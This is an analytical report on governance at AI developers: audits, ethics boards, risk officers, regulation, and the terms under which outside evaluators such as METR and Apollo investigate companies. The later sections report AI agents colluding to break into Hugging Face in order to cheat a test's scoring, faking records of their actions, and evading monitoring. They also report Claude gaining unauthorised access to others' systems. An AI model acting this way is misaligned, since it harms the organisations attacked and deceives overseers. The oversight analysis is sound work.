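The frequency of audits is harder to get right. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, and the auditors might discover a bad decision long after customers had the model. They suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals. They also see advantages in having an employee lead the audits and bring in outside specialists, because the company can then give each person only the access they need.

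The evidence that internal audit works in other industries is encouraging but thin. Schuett's 2022 paper cites a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did, though this may reflect reassurance rather than greater safety. Other studies link internal audit to better prevention and detection of fraud. But fraud usually leaves records that accountants can read, and few people can yet do the equivalent for an AI model. Schuett acknowledges that hardly anyone has expertise in both AI and auditing.

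### Ethics boards

Some companies also set up an ethics board, a group separate from the board of directors that is meant to keep the company's conduct ethical. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company has to make about the ethics board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources.

The legal structure largely determines how much power the board can have. A company can make an external board's decisions binding by contract, but the board still can't force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. An internal board can more easily learn what is happening in the company, but senior managers can abolish it, and its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice.

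Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board whose decisions were binding, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it through a separate trust. Meta accepted an outside veto on individual posts, where being overruled does the company little harm, but the board has no say over the release of Meta's AI models.

Advisory boards have a worse record. Google closed its external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over the choice of members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, did not consult its ethics board before announcing in 2022 that it planned to develop Taser-equipped drones for use in schools. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan but left the board with two members. Later that year Axon announced a new board that would give feedback on a limited number of products.

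Procedural details can matter as much as legal form. If a board needs too large a majority to act, it may be unable to decide anything, and if only the company can call a meeting, the board can't respond to an emergency. Axon's board held two official meetings a year, which would be far too few for a developer that releases a major model every few months.

### What experts said in 2023

These proposals have broad support among specialists. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts at AI developers, universities and civil society groups in April and May 2023, and 51 replied (55.4%). Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what leading developers should do, though some statements were optional and received fewer answers.

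| Practice | Share who agreed | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Review research for possible harms before publishing it | 98.0% | 51 |
| Commission outside audits of governance | 86.5% | 37 |
| Have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 86.3% | 51 |
| Require at least two people to make critical decisions | 84.2% | 38 |
| Have a board risk committee | 81.1% | 37 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 |
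| Treat internal deployment much like external deployment | 77.8% | 36 |
| Adopt a company-wide risk management framework | 56.9% | 51 |

The average for all 50 statements was 85.2%, so internal audit was about as popular as the average statement and a chief risk officer was slightly less popular. The low figure for a company-wide framework mostly reflects unfamiliarity, since a quarter of respondents said they didn't know.

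The researchers think the abstract wording raised agreement. Supporting a board risk committee in principle is easier than agreeing that it should be able to stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes. The sample also leaned towards people the researchers already knew of. Respondents who worked at AI developers were more favourable overall than other respondents, which suggests that a developer proposing these changes would find some support among its own staff. But the survey measured opinion, and the experts had no results from AI developers to base their opinions on.

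### Do stronger risk officers make a difference?

The most relevant evidence comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored about 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and its board's risk committee was experienced and met often.

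Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, smaller losses on the worst trading days and better overall returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also predicted a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. The risk officer's status seems to matter, since the index measured the officer's rank and pay as well as whether the post existed.

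The study can't prove that powerful risk officers caused the better results, because a cautious board might both hire a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. The economists tried to adjust for this statistically but couldn't assign risk officers to banks at random.

Risk management is also easier to judge at a bank than at an AI developer. Loans go bad every year and share prices move every day, while a catastrophe caused by an AI model may happen once or never. A bank's owners also bear many of the losses from its bad loans. If an AI model causes a disaster, most of the losses may fall on people outside the company, so an AI developer's directors have less financial reason to listen to a risk officer.

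The finding about status probably applies best to AI developers. OpenAI's head of safety would score poorly on rank by the bank study's standards, because there are two layers of research management between her and the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2025 procedure, would score very well on rank but probably not on independence.

### What NASA learned from Columbia

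The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't try to get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation and safety culture as well as the foam. Managers had been under pressure to complete a section of the space station by February 2004, and the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money.

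The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. They pointed to the US Navy, which separated similar decisions from schedule pressure after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 and had not lost a submarine certified under the new programme.

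An AI developer could adopt much of this. At OpenAI, a technical authority would take over the chief executive's final say on whether safeguards are sufficient. It would also decide whether to relax a requirement because of a competitor. It would have its own budget for staff and chips, so research leaders couldn't weaken it by refusing its requests, as OpenAI's leadership reportedly did to the Superalignment team.

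NASA's later experience also shows the limits of this, because its administrator could still accept a risk that safety officials opposed. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. Their objections were on record, and the public knew about them before the launch. OpenAI has not promised the same for objections from its Safety Advisory Group.

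The comparison between NASA and AI developers is weaker for technical requirements. NASA's engineers had detailed specifications, so anyone could see when a manager wanted an exception. For example, the shuttle's external tank was not supposed to shed foam that could damage the shuttle. AI developers have clear thresholds for some dangerous capabilities but few comparable specifications for how honest or controllable a model must be, so the authority would first have to write them. The Columbia report is also a single investigation done in hindsight, so it is better evidence of why one failure happened than of how often its remedy will work.

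### When the auditor has nobody to tell

A company can adopt one of these structures without it having any effect. It can appoint a chief risk officer with no staff, or an audit team that only checks whether forms are signed. A superficial audit can be worse than none, because directors may become less vigilant. Directors could limit superficial auditing by asking auditors for examples of decisions that changed after an audit, although a company that manages its risks well would have fewer examples.

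Senior managers can also compromise an auditor's independence informally, for example by deciding who gets ahead. Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for internal auditors in every industry, which is why he wants outside auditors too. A board can help protect internal auditors' independence by hiring the head of audit, setting their pay and requiring its consent to dismiss them.

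Capture is a more serious problem at founder-controlled companies, because even an auditor who is independent of management reports to a board that may not be independent of it. At Meta, directors who receive an alarming audit report can do little if Mark Zuckerberg disagrees. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could act on such a report despite the founders' influence. An internal auditor would probably be most useful at OpenAI, where the auditor would give the Safety and Security Committee a source of information separate from management.

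The strongest practical objection to audits is that they can delay releases. Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. He thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and fixing them could have added weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be good for society and possibly for the company, since rushed launches can be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

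That example supports his case less than it seems to, because investors punished Alphabet for a visible factual error and might not react to a dangerous capability that nobody has yet exploited. But the objection applies mainly to audits that a model has to pass before launch. Reviewing the last three release decisions while engineers work on the next model would delay development very little.

### What the rules now require

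The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to requiring all three lines. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter for the European Commission. Under that chapter, a company can meet its duty to allocate responsibility by assigning four roles. The board or a similar body oversees the risks, and managers are responsible for handling them. An executive who doesn't run research or product development supports and monitors those managers. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the whole process works.

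The condition on the monitoring executive seems to rule out Glaese, whose job at OpenAI combines research and safety. OpenAI could meet the condition by giving the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

Under the code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists signs of such a culture, including staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. These signs are sensible, but a company could score well on a survey because employees who had concerns had already left.

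Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will interpret the code.

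California's SB 53 leaves much more to the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices, its use of outside assessors and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't require a chief risk officer, an internal auditor or a board committee, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a weak structure. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

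New York revised its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will add audits from 2028. The value of those audits will depend on whether auditors can examine how a company made a decision or only check whether it has the right documents.

The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not Microsoft, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. A board committee with its own auditor could be a real check, but no court can enforce the accord.

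| Rule | What it adds to the three lines | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Managers who own the risk, an executive to challenge them, and assurance to the board | Voluntary, and Meta hasn't signed |
| California's SB 53 | A duty to publish a framework and follow it | No required challenger or auditor |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
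| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits | They don't begin until 2028 |
| White House Accord | A board committee and an outside auditor | Unenforceable |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how little a company may say in public about these duties. Its section on responsibility mostly names companies instead of people. One subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. OpenAI promises legal and compliance reviews, and an assessment of the framework at least once a year, but doesn't mention an internal auditor. The published document is only a summary of the one OpenAI uses for the European code, so the full version may name someone.

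OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The result would be close to a safety case, which could be tested using the three lines model. The people who built the model would write the argument, and evaluators who don't work for them would look for flaws in it. An auditor would then check whether the evaluators had enough time and access to do this properly. Without the last two steps, the safety case would contain only the company's untested reasoning.

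### Research that nobody has to publish

None of these laws and agreements appears to require a developer to publish its safety research, or to have anyone check why it blocked a paper. SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments when a developer releases a new frontier model, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. The act therefore makes it hard for a developer to hide a finding that its model can help make a biological weapon, but the developer could still withhold a study of job losses, emotional dependence or a rival's safer model without violating it.

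The governance literature mostly treats publication as a danger. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of experts supported reviewing the harm that publishing research might do. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that an ethics board could oversee publications, mainly to stop harmful information from spreading. These concerns are legitimate, but a company that adopted all of this advice would have several people assigned to consider whether a paper should stay private and possibly nobody assigned to consider whether it should be published. The survey also invited experts to name missing practices, and one suggestion was that developers should publish their ethics and safety research.

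The three lines model could easily cover publication. Research managers would still decide on papers, but someone who doesn't work in product, legal or communications could challenge a refusal. Once a year, the internal auditor would compare the safety papers that reviewers refused or long delayed with those they approved, and report any pattern to a board committee. A developer probably refuses few enough papers for one person to read them all, and the papers wouldn't have to leave the company.

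A developer could go further and let an external ethics board hear appeals from authors, under a contract that makes its rulings binding. Companies have resisted giving outsiders binding power over launches, but publishing one paper usually hurts a company less than delaying a model. The board could let the company remove trade secrets and instructions for attacks, and require it to publish the rest.

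The European code's anonymous staff surveys could help uncover studies that researchers never proposed because they feared the reaction, if companies added a question about such studies.

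## Can outside evaluators publish what they find inside a company?

Internal auditors, board committees and staff surveys all leave a company to investigate itself. OpenAI let outsiders investigate after a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

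### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

The extra days gave the evaluators more than four times as many transcripts. On the first two visits, they had about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's reasoning and actions. After the evaluators pointed out gaps in their draft report, OpenAI gave them more material, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

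Three people couldn't read all of this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, overlooked data, and in one case reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying to them but couldn't rule it out. The investigators' totals are probably more reliable than their accounts of individual agents, since they couldn't check many of those accounts by hand.

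They found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, though every fake they found was a small, obvious experiment.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions. OpenAI proposed one of them, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It also chose the dates the inquiry would cover. The inquiry left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May, their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The public report is therefore much more informative about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff did, which a board or a regulator would also need to know.

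OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It cut some figures and some context about the training and use of the main model in the attack. It also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They marked important cuts in the text and wrote at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. That statement is useful because the investigators were free to omit or change it, which could have alerted readers that OpenAI was hiding something important without revealing what it was.

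METR had less freedom to publish than this in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed this requirement at the top of the post.

In a separate pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

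### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic had let METR comment on its redactions before. In 2025, METR read both the full and public versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and told readers that the redactions were justified on balance (METR, 2025).

In September 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it, and let Anthropic's staff share confidential information with METR. Anthropic had at first found only three incidents because its AI-assisted search missed some transcripts. It found those transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, while assembling material for METR before the investigation properly began.

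A broader arrangement followed on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was redacted, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*).

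METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Excluding customer data makes little difference to most safety investigations. Excluding privileged material could matter more, because a company can route a sensitive study through its lawyers, and METR would then have no right to read it. Excluding architecture details is the most awkward, because METR might find that a new Claude model was harder to monitor without being able to examine the design that caused it.

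Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The bottom tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

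Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of established procedure. He expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The Hugging Face inquiry supports his point, since three people there had to rely on an AI model they didn't trust.

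### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it over the break-in. The company said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which provides for outside assessment.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has the most detailed published terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

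OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions. It can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not solely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

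The rules on publication are more generous than those on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but again not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently.

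Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs. If August is outside the agreed period, Apollo may not get the logs and would then have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and engineers' mistakes, but it also lets the company keep a true account out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

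METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, and its access includes intermediate versions of the model and the records of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring itself.

Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions. This could produce the first outside account of whether bad results change what OpenAI releases, but neither side appears to have committed to the follow-up yet.

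Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but also plans to publish some. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to product development than to an audit.

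METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts access to companies' models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who can refuse access | Who can redact, and on what grounds | Can the evaluator disclose a redaction? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry | Both sides agreed the questions; OpenAI chose the dates | OpenAI | OpenAI, for any non-public information | Yes, in agreed wording or a general statement | No fee; about $400,000 of free model use from OpenAI |
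| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI, for sensitive information | Not independently | No fee to METR; Redwood unclear |
| Anthropic and METR | METR, across risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic, for excluded categories | Anthropic, for narrow categories | Yes, and METR can dispute it | No fee |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI, on security, property or technical grounds | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not for being unfavourable | Yes, with its effect on the conclusions | Unclear |
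| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and METR agreed on one training run; METR sets priorities within it | Depends on "agreed access" | Unclear | Unclear | No fee |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI, which approves models, documents and staff in advance | Results on internal-only models stay private; other grounds unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and improving training runs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

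### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, meaning outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic hadn't yet published its detailed terms, so he can't have promised to copy each of them. But he spoke of "employee-like access", and the November agreements fall well short of that, because an ordinary employee can message a colleague without management choosing the colleague first. thezvi notes that the evaluators don't get access to Slack, where much of a company's informal discussion happens.

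The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October all said it was retreating from the pledge. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised the access publicly, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support him on the main point.

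Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had the final say over much of the work and gave each evaluator different terms. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment, including OpenAI's internal incidents. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the four projects were a reasonable first step.

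OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that norms for this kind of assessment "have yet to be standardized". Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reports that the company also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The article is a weak source that retells an NPR report.

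The security concern is reasonable because METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and a researcher who has seen one company's training methods can't forget them when evaluating the other. That could justify keeping model designs from evaluators or assigning different people to each company. It is a much weaker reason for OpenAI to choose the interviewees, since an approved employee can leak a secret as easily as anyone else. The lack of a standard was no longer a strong excuse either, because Anthropic had published workable terms a month earlier.

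Apollo defended its pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure. This is plausible, given how much METR's terms have improved since June, but Apollo had a reason to speak well of an agreement it had just signed. It had not said when its four months would start, so its reports are unlikely to appear before spring 2027.

### Needing to be invited back

Evaluators depend on developers for access even when they take no money from them. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. These considerations affected their judgment when they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions, but they stood by their main claims.

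An evaluator can soften a report without writing anything false. It can describe a failure as a limitation, leave out a finding that has thinner evidence than the rest, or accept a redaction it would otherwise have contested. It may do this even if the company makes no threats. Suppose an evaluator hopes to do four more assessments at a company and thinks a blunt report would raise the chance of losing all of them by 30 percentage points. A blunt report would then mean 1.2 fewer future assessments on average. If the evaluator believes those assessments will protect the public, it can soften the report without feeling it has done wrong, which makes the pressure harder to resist than a bribe.

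Anthropic's tiers of access and publication rights could add to this. The company has said it will consider moving SecureBio to a higher tier after the current review. SecureBio may deserve that, but it will be writing about Anthropic while it waits for the company's decision.

Clear publication rights reduce the pressure because the evaluator doesn't have to get permission for each draft. For METR's risk report of May 2026, for example, four developers could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The right to disclose redactions also helps, since a company that cuts too much will have to explain why. A deadline for the company's review would stop it from delaying a report until interest in the model has faded. METR asked developers in October for timely publication, private interviews with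 staff and openness about limits on access. Private interviews would also protect employees, who have seen OpenAI fire three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information.

A company can still decline to renew an agreement. A contract that guaranteed access for two or three years would remove most of the risk of publishing a blunt report until renewal approached. The company could also leave renewal to a board committee, so that the executives whose decisions the evaluator had criticised couldn't end the work. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would be an obvious choice, because it needs information that doesn't come from management.

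Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it. Those conditions cover money but not access. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fails on access, which is a more basic problem than the number of people. Examiners have a legal right to enter a bank and read its records, and the bank can't replace them with someone friendlier, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.
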